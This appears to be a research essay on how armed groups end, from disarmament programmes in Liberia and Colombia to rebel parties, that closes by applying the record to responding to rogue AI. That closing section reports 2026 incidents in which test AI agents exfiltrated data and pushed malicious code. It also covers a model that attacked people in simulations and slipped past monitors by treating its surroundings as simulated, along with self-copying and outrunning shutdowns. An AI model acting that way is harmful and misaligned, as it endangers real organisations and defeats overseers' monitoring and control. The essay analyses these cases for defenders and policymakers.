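Cash payments support former fighters until they can earn a living. Liberia paid fighters $300 each in two instalments, the second after they had left the camp, to give them a reason to go home. Paying fighters directly also makes them less dependent on their commanders. But villagers may resent seeing people who robbed them during the war get cash.

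Training usually lasts several months and teaches a trade such as carpentry or farming, and graduates often receive a set of tools at the end. But a village has work for only a few carpenters, and some graduates sell their tools. In the last step, former fighters try to settle among relatives and neighbours, some of whom may be their victims. Programmes can pay for transport and arrange meetings, but they can't make a community accept them.

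### What the programmes achieve

Sierra Leone disarmed more than 70,000 people by early 2002 and has not gone back to war. Donors regarded its programme as a model. Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein surveyed 1,043 former fighters for *Demobilization and Reintegration* (2007) and compared those who had joined the programme with those who hadn't. The two groups did about equally well at finding work, gaining acceptance, breaking with their old factions and accepting democratic politics. Former members of units that had badly abused civilians had the most trouble gaining acceptance.

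This is weak evidence that the programme failed. People who stayed out may have needed less help, in which case participants would have done worse without the programme. The programme may also have helped those who skipped the training, if collecting the guns made the whole country safer, and comparing the two groups would not show that benefit.

A bureaucratic delay in Burundi allowed a better comparison. Three organisations had contracts to deliver reintegration benefits in different parts of the country, and one was held up for about a year. Michael Gilligan, Eric Mvukiyehe and Cyrus Samii, in *Reintegrating Rebels into Civilian Life* (2013), compared former fighters who had received their benefits with similar ones in the delayed areas. The programme reduced the share of former fighters living in poverty by 20 to 35 percentage points, but it did not make them more satisfied with the peace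 process or better disposed towards the government.

In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (2016), Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan report a randomised trial of 1,123 high-risk men in Liberia. Most were former fighters, and many were mining or logging illegally. About half were offered several months of residential farm training, counselling and about $125 worth of farming supplies. Fourteen months after the programme ended, men who had accepted were farming and earning more, and had cut their hours of illegal work by about a fifth, though few had given it up completely.

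During the study, war broke out in neighbouring Ivory Coast, and recruiters sought experienced Liberian fighters. Men in the programme showed less interest in going. The effect was largest among those who were still waiting for some of their supplies and a cash payment, which suggests that people are less likely to leave when they would lose something by going. This comparison was not planned, because the delay in delivering supplies was accidental, but it supports spreading payments out. Training without any capital seemed to do little.

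Oliver Kaplan and Enzo Nussio's *Explaining Recidivism of Ex-combatants in Colombia* (2018) matched a survey of 1,485 former members of guerrilla and paramilitary groups with police records. Those with weak family ties, little education or antisocial personality traits were more likely to return to crime or armed groups, as were those living near criminal groups. These are correlations, and police records miss people who are never caught. Still, the link with nearby criminal groups suggests that even people whom a programme has prepared well may struggle to stay out of crime if it sends them to areas where such groups operate.

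These studies compare individuals within one country, so none of them tests whether DDR prevents wars. A war can restart when a few hundred men follow one commander, even if thousands of others have settled down.

### Colombia and the FARC

The FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army founded in 1964, began formal talks with the Colombian government in 2012. Voters narrowly rejected the first agreement in October 2016. The two sides signed a revised version on 24 November, and Congress approved it. The government promised land reform, help for coca farmers and ten guaranteed seats in Congress for two terms. FARC members who told a special court the truth about their crimes could avoid prison.

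About 7,000 FARC fighters in Colombia moved into 26 camps in early 2017. By September, UN monitors had collected nearly 9,000 weapons, more than one for each fighter in the camps. Liberia had collected about one for every four people who registered. About 14,000 people, including prisoners and part-time militia members, eventually qualified for benefits. They received a monthly allowance and money for small businesses, and many stayed together in the former camps to run farms and workshops. More than 11,000 were still in the reintegration programme in 2025.

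By then more than 450 of the former FARC fighters had been murdered. That was about 3 percent of those who qualified, or nearly 400 murders per 100,000 people a year, compared with about 25 for Colombia as a whole. Most former fighters are men in violent rural areas, who would face a higher risk than the average Colombian anyway, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The FARC had given up the means to protect its members, and the state often failed to protect them. When the FARC left its territory, other armed groups frequently arrived before the police did.

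Some of those groups are FARC dissidents. In mid-2016, before the agreement was final, a front in the south-eastern jungle refused to disarm. Its commander, known as Iván Mordisco, later led the largest dissident alliance. In Stedman's terms he was an outside spoiler.

Iván Márquez was an inside spoiler. He had been the FARC's chief negotiator, but in August 2019 he announced a return to war and founded a group called Segunda Marquetalia. Police had arrested his colleague Jesús Santrich on an American drug charge the year before, and Márquez said the state had betrayed the agreement. Critics thought he wanted to profit from the drug trade. A stronger legal guarantee might have kept him in the agreement if he feared extradition, but it would not have helped if he wanted the cocaine money. Even with years of evidence, it is hard to be sure which motive he had.

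The dissidents have not made the government abandon the agreement. A plausible reason, based on Kydd and Walter's model, is that the leaders who signed had handed in their weapons and nobody expected them to be able to stop Mordisco. The bigger threat was political. Iván Duque, president from 2018 to 2022, had campaigned against parts of the deal, and his government moved slowly on land reform. The Kroc Institute, an American peace research centre that monitors the agreement, judged 32 percent of the 578 commitments complete by November 2023.

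Duque's successor, Gustavo Petro, opened talks with both dissident movements. A ceasefire with Mordisco's alliance began in October 2023, but the government suspended it in three departments the following March after an attack on an Indigenous community. The alliance then split, and the part led by a commander known as Calarcá continued the talks. In 2025 officials estimated that the dissident factions had more than 5,000 members in total, many of them recruits who had never belonged to the FARC. That August a truck bomb killed seven people in Cali, and the authorities blamed Mordisco's men.

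The special court passed its first sentences in September 2025, ordering seven former FARC leaders to do eight years of reparation work for the group's kidnappings. The guaranteed seats in Congress expired in July 2026, and Petro left office in August. By November 2026, ten years after the signing, most of those who had disarmed had stayed out of the war, but others were still fighting in the rural areas the FARC had left.

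A researcher could code the outcome in Colombia as a success or a relapse. UCDP publishes data on when fighting ends both for each conflict and for each pair of opponents. The government's war with the original FARC ended in 2016 in the data on pairs, but the data on conflicts does not show Colombia's war ending that year, because the ELN, a smaller guerrilla group that had not signed the peace agreement, was still fighting.

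## When a group becomes a party, a government or a criminal business

The FARC's leaders founded a political party after they disarmed. Other armed groups have taken over countries, or carried on as drug businesses with little interest in politics. Researchers may count each of these as an ending, even if the same people are still in charge or the killing continues.

### How often rebels become parties

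Söderberg Kovacs and Martínez Lorenzo (2022), in *Peace Agreements and the Political Integration of Armed Groups*, counted 122 armed groups that signed peace agreements in civil wars between 1975 and 2018. Of these, 47 (38.5 percent) became political parties or continued as parties. A group qualified if an identifiable part of it started demilitarising and registered a party, even if the party won no votes.

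They meant to leave out groups that entered politics by winning a war, but they included at least two because those groups had signed a peace agreement first. Uganda's National Resistance Army captured the capital about six weeks after its December 1985 agreement, and the Rwandan Patriotic Front won its war in 1994, a year after signing.

Manning and Smith found a higher rate. More than half of the armed opposition groups in their data from 1990 to 2009 formed parties. The data also included groups whose wars ended without a peace agreement.

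The terms of an agreement are associated with whether a group becomes a party. Söderberg Kovacs and Martínez Lorenzo report how often each term appeared in the agreements of groups that became parties and of groups that did not. The table rearranges their figures to show how many groups became parties with and without each term.

| Term in the agreement | Became parties with it | Became parties without it |
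|---|---|---|
| Right to act as a party | 23 of 32 (72 percent) | 24 of 90 (27 percent) |
| Places in an interim government | 24 of 40 (60 percent) | 23 of 82 (28 percent) |
| Elections | 35 of 62 (56 percent) | 12 of 60 (20 percent) |
| Places in the army | 25 of 58 (43 percent) | 22 of 64 (34 percent) |
| Amnesty | 25 of 60 (42 percent) | 22 of 62 (35 percent) |
| Outside mediator or signatory | 37 of 97 (38 percent) | 10 of 25 (40 percent) |

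Groups that already want to be parties presumably ask for the right to form one, so the first row overstates the clause's effect. *Rebel-to-party transformations in civil war peace processes 1975–2011* (Söderberg Kovacs and Hatz, 2016) concluded that such clauses are neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to become a party. Cambodia's Khmer Rouge had one, but when its nominal leader came to Phnom Penh to open a party office, a crowd attacked him and ransacked the building. Many people believed the government had organised the attack. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines had no such clause and founded a party anyway.

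The 2022 brief also stresses the role of outsiders, because they took part in most of the agreements. The last row does not support this emphasis, since groups became parties about as often without outsiders as with them.

### Who survives at the polls

Benjamin Acosta argued in *From Bombs to Ballots* (2014) that becoming a party makes most sense for a group that has won some of what it wanted and has enough organisation to survive the change. Manning and Smith found that a group's political experience before the war, the character of the war and the way it ended mattered more to whether it became a party than the country's political and economic traits.

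They suspect that so many rebels form parties because democracy in these countries is weak. A rebel leader can expect to do well where the existing parties are weak. Söderberg Kovacs and Martínez Lorenzo found, however, that rebels become parties more often in democracies than in autocracies. Both may be right, since a rebel leader has little reason to run unless elections matter, and little chance of winning if the established parties are strong.

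According to Manning and Smith, most of these parties keep competing for a long time. *Rebels with a cause* (Manning, Smith and Tuncel, 2024) later traced 78 parties from 56 armed groups in 39 countries, so some groups produced more than one.

People sometimes vote for those who recently terrorised them. Sarah Zukerman Daly, an American political scientist, argues in *Violent Victors* (2022) that voters after a war care most about security. The side that came out stronger can claim credit for the peace, and voters may trust it to keep order because it has shown that it can use force. In 1997 Liberians gave about three quarters of their votes to Charles Taylor, the warlord who had started their civil war. Some may have voted for him only because they feared he would start another if he lost. Both explanations predict much the same result, so vote totals alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

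### Sinn Féin and Comunes

Neither the IRA nor the FARC won its war, but their parties have fared very differently. Sinn Féin won about 18 percent of the vote in the first election after the 1998 agreement. It overtook its moderate nationalist rival in 2003, became the largest party in the Northern Ireland Assembly in 2022 and has held the post of first minister since 2024.

The FARC's party, later renamed Comunes, won about 52,000 votes for the Senate in 2018, a third of 1 percent. It sat in Congress only because the peace agreement guaranteed it seats for two terms. In March 2026 it had to win seats in the election, and Semana's *Se acaba Comunes* (2026) reports that it won none. Vela Hoyos's *CNE ratificó la pérdida de personería jurídica del partido Comunes* (2026) reports that it had needed 584,362 votes to remain a recognised party. El Espectador's *Comunes perdió su personería jurídica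 por decisión del CNE* (2026) reports that the electoral council took away its legal status in October.

Political experience explains much of the difference between Sinn Féin and the FARC. Sinn Féin had contested elections since the early 1980s, during the IRA's armed campaign, and won 13 percent of Northern Ireland's vote in 1983. The FARC also helped found a party, the Patriotic Union, in 1985, but paramilitaries, soldiers and hired gunmen killed or abducted more than 5,000 of its members and supporters over the following years. The FARC therefore had to build a party almost from nothing in 2017.

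The FARC also had a worse reputation because it had kidnapped thousands of people, and Colombians on the left could vote for someone else. Many chose Gustavo Petro, who had belonged to another guerrilla group, M-19. That group's party won over a quarter of the vote for a constitutional assembly in 1990 and then faded, but Petro became president in 2022.

The Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone, which had promised a revolution but became known for cutting off people's hands, did no better as a party than the FARC. It registered its party only after its military defeat, when most of its leaders were in prison, and much of the money donors had promised never came. Söderberg Kovacs (2019) found in *The Legacy of a Revolution that Never Happened* that the party still kept its wartime slogans. They helped it appeal to former fighters, and its members still hoped to collect the promised funds.

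Neither party as a whole returned to war after its poor results, though Iván Márquez and some other former FARC commanders did. A successful party can also be a source of violence. Xu and Bertrand (2025) argue in *Between the ballot and the bullet* that election violence is likely where the rebels and established politicians both claimed to represent the same people during the war.

### Victory by religious groups

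Kahn's *Live and Let Die* counts victory as full success and joining the political process as partial success. By that measure, groups that have killed a moderate number of people are the most likely to succeed, though they are also the most likely to be destroyed by force. But joining politics is an unreliable sign of success, since ETA gave up violence without winning any concession on independence.

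RAND reported in 2008 that groups with more than 10,000 members had won more than 25 percent of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 had rarely won. It also found that none of the religious groups that had ended since 1968 had won.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why none of the 45 religious groups that ended had won. Of the 359 other groups that ended, 27 had won, or 7.5 percent. If religious groups had won at the same rate, the probability of no victories in 45 endings would have been about 3 percent. But only 32 percent of the religious groups had ended, compared with 62 percent of all groups, so most of them could still win.

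Victories by religious groups are still rare, but the claim that none has won is no longer true, because two have now taken power. The Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001, retook Kabul in August 2021. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a Syrian Islamist group that began as a branch of al-Qaeda and broke with it in 2016, led the offensive that captured Damascus in December 2024.

Both groups had well over 10,000 fighters by most estimates, so RAND's finding about size was a better guide to their chances than its finding about religion. The finding about size still needs some caution, because a group that seems about to win attracts recruits who want to be on the winning side. Both groups also wanted to rule one country, a far more achievable aim than al-Qaeda's caliphate, and both faced governments whose foreign backers had left or were busy elsewhere.

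### What victory did to violence

The Taliban's victory ended most of the killing in Afghanistan. The United Nations mission recorded 1,659 civilian deaths in the first half of 2021, or about 275 a month. In the 21 months after the Taliban took over, it recorded 1,095, or about 50 a month. Many of the later victims died in bombings by the local branch of the Islamic State, an enemy of the Taliban.

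The Taliban had been responsible for a large share of the earlier deaths, so much of this fall in deaths came from their ending attacks once they had won. They then used force as rulers. By mid-2023 the UN mission had documented at least 218 killings of former officials and soldiers, despite the amnesty the Taliban had promised. The Taliban also flog people in public and ban girls from secondary school. Jones and Libicki's definition of terrorism excludes governments, so the Taliban's murder of a former policeman could count as terrorism before they took power in August 2021 but not afterwards.

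Some of the violence moved from Afghanistan to Pakistan. The Pakistani Taliban, a separate group from the Afghan Taliban, has havens in Afghanistan, and its attacks in Pakistan increased sharply after 2021. Pakistani and Afghan forces fought each other in October 2025 and again in February 2026.

Violence did not fall as clearly in Syria. The front lines had hardly moved since a ceasefire in 2020, so there was less fighting to stop. HTS formally dissolved in January 2025, and its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president. In March, after supporters of the old regime attacked the new security forces, government troops and allied militias killed members of the Alawite minority along the coast. UN investigators estimated that about 1,400 people died, most of them civilians. In July, fighting between Druze militias, Bedouin tribesmen and government forces killed more than 1,000 people in the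 southern province of Suwayda. In January 2026, the army took much of the north-east from the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces before the two sides agreed to merge.

HTS would have an end date under RAND's rules, even though its former commanders now lead an army. Like them, the Taliban no longer need to fight as insurgents, though they have kept their name.

### How crime changes a group

A group of 1,000 fighters who each earn $300 a month needs $3.6 million a year for wages. If 10,000 supporters covered this, each would have to give $360 a year, which is a lot for a poor farmer. A toll of $200 a kilo on 18 tonnes of cocaine would raise the same amount. The UN estimated Colombia's potential cocaine output in 2023 at more than 2,600 tonnes.

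A group with that kind of income depends less on public goodwill, so backlash hurts its finances less. It can also hire people who don't care about its cause. Jeremy Weinstein argued in *Inside Rebellion* (2007) that groups with easy money tend to attract opportunists, who are more likely to abuse civilians, while poor groups have to rely on people who believe in the cause.

The kind of crime also affects how a group changes. To tax drugs, a group must control fields, roads or ports, so its commanders may start to choose territory for profit. Extortion requires only that local people be afraid, but it turns supporters into victims. Kidnappers need hiding places and guards, and each abduction gives another family a reason to hate the group. In all these businesses, commanders who earn their own money become harder for a leader to control, and they may lose more from peace than they gain.

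In *Crime Pays* (2020), James and Scott Piazza found that terrorist groups involved in crime survived longer. This makes sense because criminal income can replace lost donations and pay for new recruits and bribes. But groups that last longer also have more time to take up crime, and observers have more time to notice it, so the link probably runs in both directions.

Criminal income doesn't always replace political aims. The FARC, Cronin's example of a group that moved on to crime, taxed coca for decades and still disarmed in return for a political agreement. The Taliban taxed opium during the war, then banned poppy growing in April 2022. The UN estimated that cultivation fell by 95 percent the following year.

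### From the AUC to the Clan del Golfo

The United Self-Defence Forces of Colombia (AUC), an alliance of right-wing paramilitaries, formed in 1997 to fight the guerrillas. Landowners and drug traffickers had founded many of its member groups. The AUC massacred villagers it accused of helping the guerrillas. Its leader, Carlos Castaño, said in 2000 that about 70 percent of its money came from drugs.

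The AUC declared a ceasefire in 2002 and began talks with the government. Between 2003 and 2006 more than 31,000 people demobilised, many more than the AUC was thought to have, and handed in about 18,000 weapons. Leaders who confessed could expect five to eight years in prison. Other paramilitaries murdered Castaño in 2004, before the demobilisation was complete.

By RAND's rules this was a political ending, but some mid-level commanders soon rearmed and others had never demobilised. The government called the new groups "criminal bands", which distinguished them from the AUC and from the armed conflict.

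In *Organized Violence after Civil War* (2016), Daly studied 37 of the paramilitary groups and traced their different paths mainly to where they had recruited. Men who had joined near home stayed in touch after they disarmed, so their commanders could call them back. Men from elsewhere scattered, and their old organisation weakened. Peace was most fragile where a group that recruited locally had been next to one that recruited elsewhere, because only the second lost its strength.

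The AUC's largest successor, usually called the Clan del Golfo, emerged in Urabá, a banana-growing region near Panama with good smuggling routes. Daniel Rendón Herrera, whose brother had commanded the AUC there, led it until police arrested him in 2009. Its members instead use a name that presents them as a political army.

One later leader, Dairo Antonio Úsuga, known as Otoniel, had demobilised twice, first with the People's Liberation Army and then with the paramilitaries. The People's Liberation Army, a left-wing group, made peace in 1991 and is one of the 47 groups that Söderberg Kovacs and Martínez Lorenzo count as parties. Soldiers and police captured Otoniel in 2021. When Colombia extradited him to the United States in May 2022, his men shut down towns across the north for days.

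By 2025 officials thought the group had about 9,000 members. It began talks in Qatar with the government that September, and in December the United States added it to its list of foreign terrorist organisations. It mostly fights over drugs, illegal gold and extortion, but it also governs villages and threatens community leaders, so its criminal activity is hard to separate from its political activity.

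Murders in Colombia nevertheless fell from almost 29,000 in 2002 to about 17,500 in 2006. The demobilisation probably contributed, though the government was also expanding the army and police and driving the FARC out of populated areas.

### Organisation, political violence and total violence

Researchers could record the end of the organisation, the end of its political violence, or a fall in total violence. In these five cases, the three measures often give different results.

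| Group | Organisation | Its political violence | Total violence in the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRA | Sinn Féin continues | Ended | Fell to very low levels |
| FARC | Disarmed, and its party lost legal status | Ended for the original group, but dissidents fight on | Still high in many rural areas |
| Taliban | Continues as the government | Insurgency ended, repression followed | Fell sharply |
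| HTS | Formally dissolved, but its leaders govern | Insurgency ended, killings by government forces followed | No clear lasting fall, with mass killings in 2025 |
| AUC | Ended in 2006 | Successors still attack community leaders | Murders fell by about 40 percent from 2002 to 2006 |

The best sign that the IRA ended is that its attacks stopped, because its political wing is stronger than ever. The original FARC ended both as an army and as a source of political violence, but neither measure shows whether a farmer in dissident territory can safely go out. For the Taliban, total violence shows the biggest change, but it does not count what the government does to people without killing them.

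HTS appears to have ended only if researchers track it by name. The AUC no longer exists as an organisation either, but its political violence has not fully ended, and a researcher who stopped counting in 2006 would have missed the growth of the Clan del Golfo.

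## What the record implies for responding to rogue AI

Governments and AI companies have begun to plan for AI systems that people can no longer control. Like governments facing terrorist groups, they can look for the particular systems causing harm or disrupt the environment those systems depend on.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) defines a rogue AI as a system that operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Such a system need not be hostile or especially capable.

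Detection and disruption means monitoring AI systems, identifying which one is responsible for an incident, and cutting off particular accounts, machines or data centres. Large-scale force means disabling networks, electricity or electronics across a region or more, with or without weapons.

No published study seems to have used data on how armed groups end to choose between these responses. *Beyond Misuse*, from the CTC at West Point, reports that research on AI and terrorism is mostly about how violent groups use AI, how that use may change, and how AI can help counterterrorism. The comparison below is therefore the author's inference.

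### Pulses, shutdowns and counter-AI tools

Vermeer considers only the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens large numbers of people and the survival of the American government. The paper examines three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone. It leaves out deterrence, persuasion and local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, although Vermeer thinks these probably belong in an overall strategy.

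The most drastic measure is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. One detonation could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would be close to full strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150.

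Even that might not destroy the right machines. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the strength of the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Power lines are more exposed because long wires pick up more of the pulse. The attack might leave millions of people without electricity while many of the targeted computers survived. Other nuclear powers could also mistake it for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

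A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. But the internet has few central points from which it can be shut off. Twelve organisations run the root servers that help turn website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. The US government might be able to shut these servers down, but many networks keep their own copies of the records, and software can use numerical addresses directly.

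Cutting the internet's physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks join, and hundreds of undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some would take other routes. Banks, emergency services and water systems would lose connections they rely on, and the people trying to remove the AI would have to work without the internet.

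The third option is specialised software. One kind would spread across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue AI and delete it. Tight restrictions might make it lose to an opponent that had none, but without them its designers might lose control of it too. Governments could give it whole data centres, which would be an advantage over a rogue AI that had to find machines wherever it could.

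Vermeer finds these tools somewhat more promising than the other two options, but nobody knows whether they would work. Where authorities can identify specific targets, Vermeer prefers measures such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres. That makes detection important, since someone has to find the targets first.

### Exercises and response plans

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. About 50 people took part in total, including current and former American officials. They played senior members of the government advising the president after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted systems around the world. At first they did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were still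 spreading.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI had done it. They could hardly do both, so blaming the wrong attacker in the first week might have ruined the better response.

The scenario's designers made attribution important by hiding the culprit, so the exercise can't show how often real governments would face this problem. It does show that a government willing to use force may still have trouble choosing a response. The players thought some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Once they knew a rogue AI was responsible, players in all four runs wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged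 from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

Real governments would have some of the same difficulties. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that detection relied mostly on AI developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checks. It recommends that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and that developers rehearse their procedures for raising the alarm.

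*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a more detailed plan. It separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system works against human control, from accidental ones, such as a feedback loop between automated systems that moves too fast for people to stop. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers, which cut connections automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices crash. For adversarial incidents, officials would take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had confirmed the threat was gone.

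| Severity | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, counter-AI tools | Automatic kill switches, checkpoints where a person must approve |
| Class 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying access to computing | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

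Class 0 is close to detection and disruption, while Class 2 is plainly large-scale force. Class 1 can be either, depending on how much officials shut down. Gruetzemacher doesn't explain how officials would detect an incident or verify what kind it was, although they would need to know the kind to choose the right column.

### How people noticed and stopped the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents took harmful actions against real organisations during security tests. Two of the bodies involved, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the AI company Anthropic, published accounts of how they found out.

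According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert they had ended every test run and isolated the relevant machines.

The behaviour had begun on 25 July, however, and AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the test as it ran. Its general network security caught the problem. Outside the institute, a maintainer of a public software project refused to approve malicious code from one of the agents. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

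Anthropic noticed its incidents much later. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching past tests on 23 July, after its competitor OpenAI had disclosed an incident. Staff stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and by the next had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The search covered 141,006 test runs. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and the company had not yet reached the third.

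In one of these incidents, a public software library's automatic security checks removed a malicious package after about an hour. In another, the AI model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. That may have been luck, because Anthropic reported in September that when researchers reran the test from points partway through, the model usually continued.

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, sent 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case as serious. For later tests, it built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

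These cases support detection and disruption, since nobody needed to shut down a network or a power grid. But the agents ran on systems that the testers or their partners could switch off, and the testers had kept records. The cases provide little evidence about how well the same approach would work against a system that had spread to other people's computers.

### The percentages and the reasons behind them

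RAND attributes 40 percent of group endings to police and 7 percent to armies. These figures can't serve as odds for rogue AI because they describe human organisations, and selection effects make them a poor guide even to those. No comparable list of rogue AI systems exists. A list drawn from the 2026 disclosures would also have a selection effect, because it would include only detected incidents.

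The reasons policing works may be more useful, but each needs checking. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how investigators might use public information to detect AI systems outside human control, reports that the specialists interviewed for it doubted that methods for tracking human attackers would transfer directly. One thought the comparison could still help if analysts stated which assumptions they kept and which they dropped. The case for policing depends on at least four assumptions that matter here.

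### Small size

Police do best against small groups, partly because a few arrests can remove most of the members. How hard a rogue AI is to shut down depends less on the number of copies than on how many separate parties control the machines running them. A company might switch off a thousand copies in its own data centre with a few commands, but switching off a hundred copies on machines in 40 countries could require help from dozens of companies and governments.

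Software can also multiply much faster than a terrorist group can grow. If ten copies of a rogue AI doubled in number every day, there would be 80 after three days, roughly how long AISI's agents were active before the alert, and more than 160,000 after two weeks. The growth rate is invented, and a shortage of suitable machines would slow a real system, but the example shows why a delay that police could tolerate with a terrorist group might be disastrous with a rogue AI.

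The premise about size therefore applies only partly to rogue AI. A system in one place is easier to stop than one spread across many, but it may not stay there for long.

### Informants

Police rely on neighbours who report suspicious activity and on prisoners who talk. For a rogue AI, the closest equivalent to neighbours is the people who run the websites and machines it uses. In September 2026, volunteers kept finding new sites where stray AI agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The maintainer who rejected the malicious code played a similar role. Employees of AI companies may know even more, and Somani and colleagues recommend reporting channels and legal protection for those who come forward.

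But outsiders can't be the main source of information. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed intrusions into their own systems, and someone who rents out computers may not know what a customer is running. Activity logs and automated monitoring have to provide much of the information that neighbours provide in a terrorism investigation.

A captured AI system's statements are also unreliable evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined the Anthropic model behind most of the actions in AISI's incident. In simulations, the model frequently attacked people even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the same model's incident in Anthropic's own tests, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat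 its surroundings as simulated.

Investigators have one large advantage over detectives questioning a prisoner, because they can restart a model from the same point many times, change one piece of evidence, and see whether its behaviour changes. What they learn should apply to every identical copy. They can therefore detect a rogue model without a confession, but they need access to the model or good records of what it did.

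### Losses that are hard to replace

The premise that groups replace their losses slowly applies least well to rogue AI. Suppose police cut a group of 100 members to ten. If the group kept losing a fifth of its members and gaining 20 recruits each year, as in the earlier example, it would need about ten years to get back to 90. If defenders deleted 90 percent of the copies of a rogue AI whose numbers doubled every day, it would recover fully in less than four days.

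A new recruit has to learn to forge papers or build bombs, while a new copy of an AI model has all the abilities of the original. But copying can fail, and in one test of self-copying agents, about 37 percent of full attempts succeeded, according to Import AI (2026).

A copy of a rogue AI needs somewhere to run, and the most capable models require expensive chips, a lot of electricity, and someone to pay for both. Defenders can therefore do more lasting damage by closing accounts, securing stolen machines and blocking access to large computing clusters than by deleting copies one at a time. They can also fix a security flaw that all the copies rely on. Disruption therefore differs from a series of arrests, because defenders mainly have to remove the AI's means of replacing lost copies.

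The evaluation group METR concluded in 2024 that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down rogue AI running on hidden groups of machines, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*.

### Force that creates recruits

When soldiers kill or imprison the wrong people, relatives and neighbours may join the group. A rogue AI can copy itself without recruiting angry people, so one of the best arguments against indiscriminate force in counterterrorism largely does not apply to it.

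Harm to people can still weaken the response. If officials shut down a region's power or internet on weak evidence, companies may hesitate to report the next incident, and foreign governments may refuse to help. Defenders need those reports and that help to find the remaining copies. Northern Ireland's internment policy gives some reason for caution, since officials who rely on bad information can make the public less willing to supply better information.

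### Bargaining with AI systems

Some writers propose something like a political settlement. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems would have less to gain from conflict with people if they could own property and make contracts. Other proposals would reward a system for revealing goals its developers did not intend, which is closer to Italy's reduced sentences for informers than to the Good Friday Agreement. Either kind of deal faces a severe commitment problem, because a developer could retrain or delete the system after it had cooperated, and a deal with one copy might not bind the others. The system's goals would also have to be stable enough for a deal to satisfy them. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, the rogue AI did not communicate, and players said they needed to understand its motives before they could talk to it.

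### Why governments might still need force

The Tamil Tigers held territory where police could not reach them. A rogue AI could be in a similar position if it controls the machines it runs on, or if the people responsible for those machines can't or won't switch them off. Closing its account would then achieve little.

Shutting down a network also affects copies of a rogue AI that nobody has found. This matters much more for software than for terrorist groups, because a single surviving copy could spread again. If the AI is multiplying quickly, a crude shutdown today may do less harm than a precise one next week. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped control but still depends on machines that people can identify. A government is more likely to act in time if it has already settled its legal powers and prepared to cut off a data centre or a section of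 the network.

A LessWrong post, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, describes an exercise in which players unplugged all the servers internationally. Securing everything took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players judged that they had lost. The exercise illustrates how even drastic measures may come too late, but it isn't evidence about how a real crisis would end, because the result depends on what the game assumed the AI could do.

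Gruetzemacher adds that preparations for a shutdown could deter an AI system from trying to take control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) questions whether deterrence would work, because a powerful rogue AI may not weigh threats as a human adversary would. It suggests that even physical force might become ineffective once such a system could copy itself and secure its own computing and energy. But a shutdown that works would be useful even if the threat of it did not deter the AI.

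Governments would still need a way to decide when the damage from a response was worth accepting. Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures when the incident threatens about as much harm as the measures would cause. That rule needs to account for the chance that the measures fail. Suppose a shutdown would cause 50 units of harm and has a 40 percent chance of preventing 100 units. The incident threatens twice as much harm as the shutdown would cause, but the shutdown would prevent only 40 units on average, so it isn't worthwhile. If better backup supplies of food, medicine and power cut the shutdown's harm to 30 units, it becomes worthwhile. If the incident threatens 10,000 units, even a 1 percent chance of preventing that harm would justify a shutdown that causes 50.

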